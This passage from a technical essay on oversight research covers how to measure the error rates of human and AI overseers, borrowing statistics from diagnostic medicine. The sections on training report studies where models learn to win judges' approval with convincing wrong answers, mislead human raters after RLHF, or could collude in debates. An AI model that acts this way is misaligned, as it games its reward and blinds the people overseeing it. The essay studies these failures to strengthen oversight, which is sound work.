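Criminal trials offer a real example. Spencer discusses an analysis by Gastwirth and Sinclair of 411 US trials for burglary and car theft in which both the judge and the jury gave a verdict. Using Hui and Walter's method, with the two crimes as the two populations, Gastwirth and Sinclair estimated that juries acquitted 19% of guilty defendants and judges only 1%. Spencer doubts the assumption that every case carries the same risk of error, because cases differ in difficulty and in the strength of the evidence. If the evidence against a guilty defendant is weak, judge and jury may both acquit, and the model will tend to count their agreement as evidence of innocence.

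If researchers know which questions are hard, and how accurate the expert is on hard and easy questions, they can correct each group separately. In the example, this gives the overseer's true accuracies of 95% and 65%. Researchers should define the groups before seeing any verdicts, for instance by the level of education a question requires. If they counted a question as hard whenever the overseer and the expert disagreed about it, the two would agree on every "easy" question, whatever their accuracy.

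### Models that include difficulty

When nobody knows which questions are hard, a latent class model can treat difficulty as another hidden quantity. In a latent trait model, each question i has a number u_i drawn from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The probability that rater j accepts a correct answer to that question is

Φ(a_j + b_j × u_i)

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the same bell curve. The number a_j sets how readily the rater accepts correct answers in general, and b_j sets how much the question matters. If every b_j is zero, the raters are conditionally independent. The rater's sensitivity, averaged over all questions, is

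Φ(a_j / √(1 + b_j²))

For example, a rater with a = 1.19 and b = 1 has an average sensitivity of 80%. The rater accepts a correct answer 99% of the time on a question one standard deviation easier than average, and 58% of the time on a question one standard deviation harder. Wrong answers have their own values of a and b.

A multivariate probit model is more flexible than the latent trait model. It gives every rater a hidden score for each answer, and the rater accepts the answer if the score is above zero. Each pair of raters has its own correlation between scores, so five raters have ten correlations for correct answers and ten for wrong ones. The latent trait model derives each set of ten from only five values of b.

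Machine-learning researchers have a simpler model called GLAD. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, proposed it in 2009 for large collections of images labelled by strangers of unknown skill. The probability that rater j labels item i correctly is

1 / (1 + exp(−α_j × β_i))

Here α_j is the rater's ability and 1/β_i is the item's difficulty. As an item becomes harder, β_i approaches zero and everyone's accuracy approaches 50%. A negative α describes a rater who is wrong more often than right, perhaps deliberately. An overseer with α = 1 is right 95% of the time on items with β = 2.94 and 65% of the time on items with β = 0.62. An overseer with α = 2 would be right 99.7% and 78% of the time on the same items.

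GLAD makes two strong assumptions. The first is that a question's difficulty changes every rater's log-odds of being right by the same factor. In the example above, the overseer's log-odds are 4.8 times as high on easy questions as on hard ones, but the expert's are only 2.6 times as high, so GLAD can't reproduce both raters exactly. The second is that a rater with positive ability is never more likely to be wrong than right, so GLAD can't represent questions about popular misconceptions, on which capable people do worse than a coin flip.

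*Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues, 2025) compares the latent trait and probit models with one that assumes independence, but not with GLAD. The simulations used five tests on 300 or 3,000 people, 20% of whom had the disease. The table gives the sum of the typical errors in sensitivity and specificity, in percentage points, for the best-performing version of each model.

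| Simulated data | Independence | Latent trait | Probit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, 300 people | 8.8 | 11.6 | 8.7 |
| Independent errors, 3,000 people | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Uneven correlations, 300 people | 12.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| Uneven correlations, 3,000 people | 9.3 | 13.3 | 4.2 |

In the last two rows, some pairs of tests were much more strongly correlated than others. The latent trait model had too few values of b to match these correlations, and the same values determined its estimates of accuracy, so it got worse there with more data. With 3,000 people, its 95% intervals contained the true values only 53% to 69% of the time.

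The comparison somewhat favours the probit model, since Cerullo and colleagues used that model to generate the uneven data. Its best version also benefited from an added requirement that certain correlations be positive. But oversight data probably do have uneven correlations. A question's difficulty affects every rater, while some pairs are correlated further because the overseer and the expert read the same debate, or because two language-model judges share training text.

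Few oversight studies have enough raters for either model. Four raters supply 15 frequencies, too few for the 17 unknowns in the latent trait model or the 21 in the probit model. A simplified latent trait model, which uses one b for all raters on correct answers and another on wrong ones, has 11 unknowns. With three raters, even this version has nine unknowns, and the raters supply only seven frequencies.

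### Models that fit equally well and disagree

Even with enough frequencies, the model may describe difficulty incorrectly. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that describing the dependence between tests incorrectly can bias the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. With few tests, the usual comparisons of fit may not reveal which description is wrong.

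One rival to the latent trait model is Albert and Dodd's finite mixture model, in which some cases are so clear that every test gets them right. In *Latent Class Analysis*, Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021) review earlier comparisons, which found that the two models gave substantially different estimates and that with ten tests or fewer it was usually very hard to tell which was right. The US National Institutes of Health, summarizing Albert and Dodd's work, call it "generally nearly impossible" to tell competing models apart.

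A small example shows why. Suppose four equally accurate raters judge 1,000 answers, half of them correct, and each rater is as good on correct answers as on wrong ones. They split as follows:

| Verdicts | Questions in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| All four agree | 589 |
| Three against one | 290 |
| Two against two | 121 |

If every question were equally difficult, an accuracy of 86% would fit best, but it predicts only 84 even splits. With 1,000 questions, that is a large enough mismatch to reject the model. Researchers would then add a term for difficulty, and two ways of doing so reproduce the counts exactly:

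| | Latent trait model | Finite mixture model |
|---|---|---|
| How difficulty varies | Along a bell curve (a = 1.19, b = 1) | Nobody misses 37% of the questions, and each rater gets 77% of the others right |
| Each rater's accuracy | 80% | 85% |

The raters' accuracy depends on how often they get each question wrong, but the counts show only how often they disagree. A question that 90% of raters get wrong produces as much disagreement as one that 90% get right. Under the bell curve model, a rater is more likely to be wrong than right on about 12% of questions. The finite mixture model has no such questions, so it gives a higher accuracy, 85% instead of 80%. To choose between these estimates, researchers would need to know whether their questions include any that most raters get wrong, and they can't learn that from the four sets of verdicts.

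With only three of these raters, the data wouldn't show that difficulty varies, because a model that assumes independence would fit perfectly. That model would put each rater's accuracy at 87%. With four raters, researchers may find that independence fails and still have several plausible accuracy estimates. It would be reasonable to fit more than one model of difficulty and publish all the estimates.

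### When a judge meets a different model's answers

Accuracy can also depend on which model wrote the answer. Fiedler tested whether researchers can measure a language-model judge's error rates on one model's answers and reuse those rates for another's. The biology comparison described earlier, in which the Rogan-Gladen correction made the estimate worse, was one of eight in this test.

Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered MMLU-Pro questions in four subjects. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it was sound and led to the correct answer. Fiedler used a third of the questions to measure the judges' error rates. In the shared version, the error rates came only from Qwen's answers, to simulate researchers who have already labeled an established model's answers and want to assess a new model without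 labeling more.

The gaps below are Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen's answers | True gap | Raw gap | Gap corrected with Qwen's rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 |
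| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 |
| Law, Mistral Large | 0.14 | 0.18 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 |
| Law, Gemma 4 | 0.39 | 0.49 | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 |
| Engineering, Mistral Large | 0.34 | 0.45 | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 |
| Engineering, Gemma 4 | 0.37 | 0.43 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 |

In all eight rows, the shared correction is further from the truth than the raw gap. In five rows it ranks the two models in the wrong order, and in four of those its 95% interval excludes zero, so researchers would have been confident in the wrong conclusion.

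The shared correction enlarges the raw gap but doesn't change its sign. The sign is wrong because the judge treats the two models' answers differently. In biology, Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's, and it accepted most of the wrong answers from both.

Fiedler derives the resulting bias. Suppose the judge's error rates are Se_A and Sp_A on model A's answers and Se_B and Sp_B on model B's. If researchers use B's rates to correct A's score, A's estimated accuracy will be off by

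[π_A × (Se_A − Se_B) − (1 − π_A) × (Sp_A − Sp_B)] / J_B

where π_A is A's true accuracy. For Gemma 3 in biology with Mistral Large as the judge, this comes to −46 points. The actual estimate was 24% when the true accuracy was 77%, so the formula accounts for most of the error.

Both judges rejected about a quarter of Gemma 3's correct biology answers, which suggests that the cause lies more in the answers than in either judge. Gemma 3 may often have reached the right option through faulty reasoning. The judges had to assess the reasoning, but the key covers only the final option, so a judge who rejected an answer for such a fault would be scored as wrong. Fiedler doesn't test this explanation. If it is right, some of the judges' measured errors come from a mismatch between their task and the key.

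Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. In biology this would have given a clear warning, because the intervals for both judges were far from zero. It would not have done so in mathematics, where Mistral Large's J was 0.12 lower on Gemma 3's answers but the interval just included zero. Even so, the interval for the corrected gap put one model 3 to 16 points behind the other, although the two were practically equal.

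PPI++, which used labels for both models' answers, did better. Its estimates were within 5 points of the true gap in mathematics, law and engineering, and 9 to 10 points too high in biology. The improvement comes from the separate labels. Fiedler proves that PPI++ becomes the Rogan-Gladen estimator if it has to share labels between models in the same way. Checking whether sharing is safe also requires labels for each model, so much of the labeling that sharing was meant to avoid has to be done anyway.

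### Reusing an overseer's error rates

Fiedler studied only language-model judges, but the same algebra applies to human ones. Suppose an overseer has a sensitivity and specificity of 80% on the answers of an older AI, which is right 75% of the time. A newer AI is right only 70% of the time but makes more convincing mistakes, so the overseer's specificity on its answers is 65%, while sensitivity stays at 80%. The overseer accepts 65% of the older AI's answers and 66.5% of the newer one's. If researchers correct both figures using the overseer's error rates on the older AI's answers, they get 75% and 77.5%, so the less accurate AI appears more accurate.

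Here each point of lost specificity adds half a point to the newer AI's estimated accuracy, while each point of lost sensitivity would subtract almost 1.2 points. Researchers who have to reuse old error rates can do this calculation to see how small a change in those rates would reverse their conclusion. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Ludwig and colleagues that even labels with 95% accuracy can badly bias a study if the errors are related to what it compares.

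An overseer's error rates are even less likely to carry over from one protocol to another, because protocols are designed to change them. The expert's error rates are safer to reuse if the expert labels the same questions for both protocols and doesn't read either transcript. But question difficulty can still distort the comparison. Suppose, as above, that overseers are right on 95% of the easy questions and 65% of the hard ones after consultancy. Suppose also that debate helps with the hard questions but raises needless doubts about the easy ones, so overseers are right on 75% of the easy questions and 85% of the hard ones. Average accuracy is 80% under both protocols, but the independence correction gives 83% for consultancy and 79% for debate.

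This spurious four-point gap is smaller than the ten-point gaps that Michael et al. and Khan et al. found between debate and consultancy, but it could easily determine which of two versions of debate appears better. It also disadvantages the protocol that helps more on hard questions, where people most need help. Reporting each protocol's results separately for easy and hard questions would at least show that the protocols differ in this way.

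## Persuasive debaters and error rates that change under training

An overseer's error rates can differ between two AI models because the models make different mistakes. The rates also shift in one direction during training. Developers reward a model for winning the overseer's approval, so its remaining mistakes are increasingly ones that this overseer misses. A pathogen may mutate into a form that a test misses, but the mutation isn't directed at defeating the test. Medical statisticians can therefore treat sensitivity and specificity as fixed, as does every correction described so far.

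### Specificity as a function of the AI's policy

Let θ stand for the AI's policy, meaning how it chooses its answers and arguments. The overseer's specificity then depends on θ:

Sp(θ) = P(V = 0 | T = 0, θ)

Sensitivity and prevalence depend on θ too. If the overseer's approval is the reward, training raises the share of answers the overseer accepts:

P(V = 1 | θ) = π(θ) × Se(θ) + (1 − π(θ)) × (1 − Sp(θ))

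A model can raise this share by getting more answers right, by explaining its right answers more clearly, or by making its wrong answers more convincing. All three earn the same reward. In a debate, specificity depends on both debaters' policies, so it can change when either debater improves.

A calibration study before training measures average specificity over the wrong answers the untrained model gives. Worst-case specificity is the lowest value of Sp(θ) over all the policies that training might reach. Suppose 100 kinds of wrong answer are equally common at first. One overseer rejects each kind 84% of the time. Another always rejects 84 kinds and always accepts the other 16. Both have an average specificity of 84%, so their totals in the calibration study would look alike. If the AI learns to give only the 16 kinds that the second overseer accepts, that overseer's specificity falls to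 zero, while the first overseer's stays at 84%.

### How far false acceptance rises

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small language models on grade-school mathematics problems. The reward came from another language model, the overseer, which read each solution without seeing the correct answer and was never updated. Before training, Wang set each overseer's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers. The table shows the share of wrong answers each overseer accepted (1 minus specificity) at the start of training and in steps 101 to 150.

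| Overseer | Training a model with 0.5 billion parameters | Training a model with 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% → 47% | 22% → 54% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% → 86% | 36% → 78% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% → 99% | 56% → 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% → 76% | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45% → 91% | 54% → 91% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 27% → 89% | not tested |
| OLMo-2 1B | 43% → 99% | not tested |
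| Qwen3 0.6B | not tested | 55% → 99% |

False acceptance rose in all 12 pairings. Accuracy on new problems never improved by more than 4 points, and in one pairing it fell from 33% to 2%. Overseers that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were generally less affected. An overseer's size doesn't predict the increase, since the three with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended with false acceptance rates of 47%, 76% and 89% when paired with the same trained model.

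The experiment covered one type of problem and small models, and the overseers answered yes or no without writing out their reasoning. Wang's answer key, produced by a program that extracted each final answer and compared it with the reference, also had errors. When Wang and a language model reread 300 accepted answers that the key marked as wrong, they found that 17 were correct. Twelve of these were among the 50 from one pairing, the larger model with the Qwen2.5 7B overseer, so the 54% in the table should probably be nearer 50%. Such errors matter more here than in a random sample, because a good overseer will accept many of the correct answers that the key marks as wrong.

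Training a model can also change the error rates of human overseers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about the QuALITY stories and to write programs. The rewards imitated human approval, but the people who later judged the answers took no part in the training. They had three minutes for each question about a story and ten for each program.

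| Task and source of reward | False acceptance before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, model trained on ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training. A shift toward harder questions therefore can't explain the increase, as it might in a comparison of two different models. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often. People with more time might have caught more of the errors.

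### Correcting with outdated error rates

Researchers might measure an overseer's error rates before training and keep using them afterwards. In Wang's experiment, the smaller model was right on 33% of new problems both before and after training with the Qwen2.5 7B overseer. This example assumes the overseer still accepts 80% of correct answers after training, although Wang fixed that rate only at the start.

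| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Model's true accuracy | 33% | 33% |
| Overseer accepts correct answers | 80% | 80% |
| Overseer accepts wrong answers | 16% | 47% |
| Share of all answers accepted | 37% | 58% |
| Accuracy corrected with the old rates | 33% | 65% |

The last figure comes from the Rogan-Gladen formula: (0.579 − 0.16) / (0.80 − 0.16) = 65%. The model's corrected accuracy has almost doubled, although the model is no better at mathematics. The raw acceptance rate overstates accuracy by 25 points, and the correction increases that error to 32 points. If the overseer accepted 70% of correct answers after training, the corrected figure would be 60%, and if it accepted 90%, the figure would be 71%.

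Moderate drift in the error rates is more dangerous than severe drift, which is easier to notice, because the corrected result still looks plausible. With the Qwen2.5 1.5B overseer, the false acceptance rate rose from 45% to 99%, and correcting with the old error rates would give the smaller model an impossible accuracy of more than 150%.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured both error rates before and after training. A language model graded its own answers to grade-school problems and learned to give more answers like the ones it had accepted. The share of correct answers it accepted stayed at about 96%, but the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 91%, so Youden's J fell from 0.31 to 0.06. The model's actual accuracy stayed at about 20%, but a correction using the error rates from before training would put it at about 85% after training.

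Using the new rates would remove the bias, but J is now so small that the estimate would be nearly useless. Even if researchers knew both rates exactly, the margin of error on Zhou's 1,319 test questions would be about 25 points. A panel of three models from different families would not have solved the problem, because all three accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

Zhou also ran a version that rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones. In that version, the gap between the share of answers accepted and the share correct hardly changed, which is good evidence that rewarding acceptance caused the drift. However, Zhou had kept the model from reasoning at length so that it would make many mistakes. The acceptance rate can't exceed accuracy by more than the share of wrong answers, so a more accurate model has less room to exploit its overseer. When the model could reason at length and got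 84% of the problems right, the gap was 9 points after training, compared with about 74 in the main experiment.

### When an opponent exposes false arguments

In all three experiments, the trained model had no opponent. The case for debate is that as one debater gets better at defending a wrong answer, the other gets better at exposing it, so the overseer's specificity does not necessarily fall.

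Early results gave this idea some support. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made overseers more accurate. Earlier attempts to train debaters had produced no significant improvement, but Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that training models to win debates did make overseers more accurate. However, having an opponent doesn't remove the influence of style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that slanted rhetoric in debates about detective stories shifted human verdicts by 8.6 points toward the side that used it.

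The most direct evidence comes from the 2026 experiment in which Kenton and colleagues trained a solver with and without a critic. The same model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both roles on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read the solution and the critique and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remainder. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure the results.

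| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Overseer alone | 72.6% |
| Overseer with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate's two-point gain closed 45% of the gap between training on the overseer's verdicts and training on the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy held steady as training continued with the critic, whereas it fell without one. That stability is valuable because developers who have no answer key can't tell when to stop training.

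Part of the difference may come from slower training. In the debate runs, the learning rate was a quarter as high, and only about half of each batch trained the solver, so the solver had less opportunity to exploit the overseer in the same number of steps. A run without a critic, slowed in the same way, would show how much the critic contributed.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the overseer by disabling its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Its verdicts then deteriorated faster. Adding a critic slowed the deterioration, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further. With the stronger overseer, the reply made no difference.

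They tracked the overseer with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines all four kinds of right and wrong verdict into one number. It can stay level while specificity rises and sensitivity falls, so a stable coefficient doesn't make old error rates safe to reuse. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate. The overseer must then have been rejecting many correct solutions, which means training had reduced its sensitivity rather than its specificity. Correcting with outdated error rates would make the solver look far worse than it was.

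Limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words prevented this, but a short critique may leave out the explanation of a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will exploit the overseer unless developers restrict the debaters in some way. In their commentary on the experiment, they also suggest that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will find its flaws unless something in the training prevents it. Debate provides this protection only if both AIs try to win, because two debaters who cooperate could fool the overseer.

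Whether the critic needs training is less clear. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment generated many solutions and critiques for 28 programming, proof and puzzle problems, then selected those that scored best with an overseer. On the programming problems, selecting solutions without a critic made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this, but selecting the most effective critiques made no measurable difference. By contrast, preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues suggested that an untrained critic was no better than none. The two results may be compatible, because picking the best of a few dozen samples optimizes less strongly for the overseer's approval than a full training run does.

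### Guarantees against the worst case

Even if debate slows the drift, it doesn't set a lower limit on specificity. Zhou proposes a procedure that does, in which the overseer writes down its own answer before using the AI's and accepts the AI's answer only if the two match. If the overseer's answer is independent, a wrong answer gets through only when the overseer has made the same mistake. Specificity therefore can't be lower than the overseer's accuracy on the questions the AI gets wrong.

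In Zhou's experiment, a model that solved 93% of the problems on its own accepted only about 1% of the wrong answers this way, below the limit of 7%. But the overseer has to be able to answer the question itself. On programming problems, the procedure helped the larger overseers but made the smallest one worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. Training could also weaken the guarantee if a growing share of the AI's remaining mistakes were ones the overseer also makes.

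Hilton and Irving, writing for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), propose a debate protocol that tolerates human mistakes. The debate breaks a hard question into many smaller ones, and a person answers some of them. Hilton and Irving assume that people get at most a fraction ε of such questions wrong, but nobody knows which ones.

One debater, Alice, defends a claim, and the other, Bob, attacks it. Bob may choose up to a fraction ε of the questions and change the person's answers to them however he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if she has an argument that holds whichever answers Bob changes. For example, a conclusion that needs any three of five human answers to be right still holds if two are wrong, whereas a chain of five steps fails if one is wrong.

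Other theoretical work uses the same idea. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) defines a robust computation as one whose output stays the same when a small fraction of the answers it relies on are wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) designs a protocol in which an honest debater can win with an argument that isn't too sensitive to such errors. Allowing more sensitive arguments requires more repetitions of the debate to catch wrong answers reliably, and that number can grow exponentially with the argument's depth.

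The difficulty with Hilton and Irving's assumption is deciding which questions ε refers to. Suppose people get 100 of 10,000 ordinary questions wrong, so ε is 1%. Trained debaters might steer almost every debate toward those 100. People would then be wrong in most debates, even though their error rate on ordinary questions was still 1%. Researchers can instead define ε on the questions they observe trained debaters raising, but they would still need evidence that people answer those questions well.

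A commenter on the proposal asks how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers, and points out that the questions relevant to one dispute may be a tiny share of all questions, so Bob might be able to change every answer Alice needs. One suggestion in reply is to give a sample of the questions to larger teams with more expertise and time. Another option is to raise ε until debates stop being useful and then lower it slightly, but this would show only how much error the protocol can tolerate, not how much people make.

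### Measuring the error rates again

The most practical remedy is to measure the overseer's error rates again on the trained debaters' answers and arguments. Researchers draw a random sample of the new debates, get verified labels for the answers from people who haven't read the debates, and compare these labels with the overseer's verdicts.

In the example above, a random 150 of the trained model's answers would include about 100 wrong ones. That is enough to estimate the new false acceptance rate of 47% to within 10 points and to show that the old 16% no longer holds. The new error rates are a poor basis for correcting the model's accuracy, because J has fallen from 0.64 to 0.33 and the corrected estimate would have a margin of error of more than 20 points. Counting the correct answers among the 150 would give a margin of about 7.5 points. The new error rates are more useful for scoring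 the overseer, which is the purpose of an oversight experiment.

A single new measurement of the error rates won't stay valid if training continues. In Wang's experiment, the false acceptance rate typically rose 30% of the way from its starting value to 100% within 13 to 49 training steps. Researchers should stop training the debaters before measuring, or measure again at every stage they want to report. To compare two protocols, they should first train debaters under each one, because the protocol that does better with untrained debaters may be easier to exploit after training.

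A new measurement of the overseer's error rates still applies only to the debaters tested. To learn more about the worst case, researchers can train a separate debater to get wrong answers past the overseer. The overseer's specificity against that debater is an upper limit on its worst-case specificity, since a debater trained differently might exploit weaknesses that this one missed.

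## Question sets filtered by expert agreement

The corrections so far take the questions as given. But people who build datasets for oversight research often drop questions on which experts disagree, because nobody can be sure of the right answer. This makes the answer key more accurate and the remaining questions easier. Medical researchers have a related problem when only some patients receive the reference test. Their standard correction requires a condition that filtered question sets usually don't meet.

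### When only some patients get the reference test

Some reference tests are too expensive or risky to give to everyone, and others are impossible for some patients. de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, give the example of scans for cancer that has spread. Doctors can biopsy a suspicious spot, but a clear scan gives them nowhere to take a biopsy from. Patients who test positive are therefore more likely to receive the reference test. Researchers who calculate a test's accuracy from these verified patients alone will overestimate its sensitivity and underestimate its specificity, an error called partial verification bias.

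Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, illustrates it with 1,000 people, 100 of whom have a disease. The test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Doctors verify everyone who tests positive but only a tenth of those who test negative:

| | Test positive | Test negative |
|---|---|---|
| Verified, diseased | 80 | 2 |
| Verified, healthy | 90 | 81 |
| Not verified | 0 | 747 |

Among verified people, sensitivity appears to be 80/82, or 98%, and specificity 81/171, or 47%. However, 47% of positive results and 98% of negative results are right, the same shares as if doctors had verified everyone. Verification changed how many people with each result were counted, but not the proportion of them who had the disease.

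Begg and Greenes used this fact in 1983 to correct the bias. Let V = 1 when the test is positive, T = 1 when the person has the disease and L = 1 when the person receives the reference test. By Bayes' rule,

Se = P(V = 1) × P(T = 1 | V = 1) / [P(V = 1) × P(T = 1 | V = 1) + P(V = 0) × P(T = 1 | V = 0)]

Researchers can estimate P(V) from everyone who took the test and P(T | V) from the verified people. In the example, 2 of the 83 verified negatives have the disease, so we expect 20 of all 830 negatives to have it. The corrected sensitivity is 80 / (80 + 20) = 80%. The same steps for healthy people give the correct specificity of 90%.

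The correction works only if

P(T | V, L = 1) = P(T | V)

Among people with the same test result, those whose disease status doctors verify must be as likely to have the disease as those whose status they don't verify. This holds if the decision to verify depends only on the test result. Researchers can extend the method to other information that influenced the decision, as long as they recorded it. De Groot and colleagues note that researchers can't tell from the data whether unrecorded information also influenced the decision.

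Alonzo reanalyses a heart study in which 487 emergency patients with chest pain had an ultrasound stress test, but only 78 went on to have the reference test, an X-ray of the heart's arteries. The uncorrected sensitivity was 74%, and the Begg-Greenes correction lowered it to 24%. The corrected figure depends heavily on the 28 verified patients with negative results, 15 of whom had the disease. If doctors sent those patients for the X-ray because of other worrying signs, the disease was probably rarer among the 379 unverified negatives, and the true sensitivity was higher than 24%. Without any assumption about the unverified patients, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 10% to 83%.

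The correction can also be imprecise when few false negatives are verified. If doctors in the first example had happened to find one or four instead of two, the corrected sensitivity would have been 89% or 67%, respectively. A simulation study, *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, identifies this as a general weakness of such methods.

Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022) report in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* that 221 men in their prostate cancer study tested negative on all three screening tests. Only one of them had a biopsy, and he had it because a computer reading of his scan found a suspicious lesion. Because he was chosen for that reason, his biopsy result is weak evidence about the other 220 men. Day and colleagues recommend verifying the results of a random share of the people who test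 negative.

### How oversight datasets choose their questions

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of datasets for testing whether overseers can recognise flawed solutions and say what is wrong with them. Experts marked samples as reliable if the question and its answer choices were unambiguous and ready to use. The evaluation of language models used only these samples.

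| Dataset | All samples | Reliable samples | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA (medicine) | 319 | 222 | 70% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus (science) | 396 | 382 | 96% |
| Modified TheoremQA (mathematics) | 190 | 190 | 100% |
| Python650 (programming) | 1,296 | 1,266 | 98% |
| CELS Law | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| CELS Lojban | 192 | 120 | 63% |
| CELS Surgery | 220 | 212 | 96% |

For the three CELS datasets, experts labelled each sentence of a solution. The evaluation also left out every sentence for which neither "correct" nor "flawed" had a majority among the experts. It used 1,813 of the 2,282 sentences in the reliable surgery solutions.

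The rule for keeping a question differs between datasets. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) explain in the longer version of their paper that they flagged the 97 medical questions because neither of two clinicians had chosen the answer in the original key. Those questions could have a wrong key, ambiguous wording or a correct answer that both clinicians missed. Only the last kind belongs in a test of oversight, but the rule removes all three.

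The small number of exclusions from the science dataset is misleading because its questions had already passed a stricter filter. They come from GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that GPQA's makers selected the 198 "Diamond" questions because experts answered them correctly and most skilled non-experts got them wrong. Experts in the relevant field had answered 65% of GPQA's questions correctly, or 74% after discounting mistakes they later recognised. About a quarter of their wrong answers were therefore slips, which don't suggest a fault in the question.

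The Diamond rule requires experts to succeed, which removes questions that are hard for experts, and non-experts to fail, which removes easy ones. Overseers in oversight experiments are usually non-experts too, so when working alone they will do worse on questions selected because similar people failed them than on ordinary questions. This leaves a protocol more room to help.

Filtering by expert agreement makes a question set easier than it would have been, but the set can still be hard. On the 222 medical questions that Recchia and colleagues kept, a single clinician who judged the solutions had an F1 score of 0.55, compared with 0.94 for the best language model.

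### What the filter does to a score

In the earlier example, half of 1,000 questions are easy and half are hard. The overseer is right on 95% of the easy questions and 65% of the hard ones, and experts are right on 98% and 82%. Two experts now label every question, and researchers keep only the questions on which the experts agree. Each question has two possible answers, and all errors are independent within each half.

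The experts agree on an easy question with probability 0.98² + 0.02² = 96.1%, and on a hard one with probability 0.82² + 0.18² = 70.5%. The filter therefore keeps 480 easy questions and 352 hard ones, or 83% of the total. Both experts are wrong on 16 of those 352 hard questions, so 4.6% of them have a wrong label.

Suppose a new protocol raises the overseer's accuracy on hard questions by 10 points and changes nothing on easy ones. The table compares the filtered set with the full set scored against one expert.

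| | All questions, one expert | Agreed questions only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions that are hard | 50% | 42% |
| Wrong labels in the key | 10% | 2% |
| Overseer's true accuracy | 80% | 82.3% |
| Overseer's score | 76.4% | 81.7% |
| True gain from the protocol | 5 points | 4.2 points |
| Gain in the score | 3.2 points | 3.8 points |

Filtering changes the score from 3.6 points too low to 1.7 points too high. It also removes questions on which the protocol helps, which lowers the measured gain. But the measured gain is still closer to the true 5 points than it was without the filter, because errors in the key shrink the measured difference between protocols and the filtered key has fewer errors. Of these two designs, the filtered one is better for comparing protocols.

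There is good evidence that wrong labels can seriously distort model rankings. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* reports that up to 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, were flawed. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, rose from the third-lowest score to the second-highest after the set was revised. When models answer nearly all the sound questions correctly, the flawed ones can determine the ranking.

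However, the filter does not remove every bad label. If 70% of experts get a question wrong, two of them still agree 58% of the time, and when they agree, they are wrong 84% of the time. Questions about common misconceptions can therefore pass the filter with the misconception as the official answer.

Medical researchers cause a similar spectrum effect when they drop patients whose results are unclear. Stahlmann and colleagues warn that this can make a test look more accurate than it is.

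### Why the Begg-Greenes correction fails here

In Alonzo's example, doctors skip the reference test because of the result of the test under study. Dataset makers, by contrast, drop a question because experts disagree on it, usually before any overseer has seen it. Without the overseer's verdicts on the dropped questions, researchers can't calculate P(V) for the full set.

The correction still wouldn't help if we filled that gap by having overseers judge all 1,000 questions in the example. Overseers accept half of the answers among both the kept and the dropped questions, so the correction leaves their accuracy at 82.3%, even with perfect labels for the kept questions.

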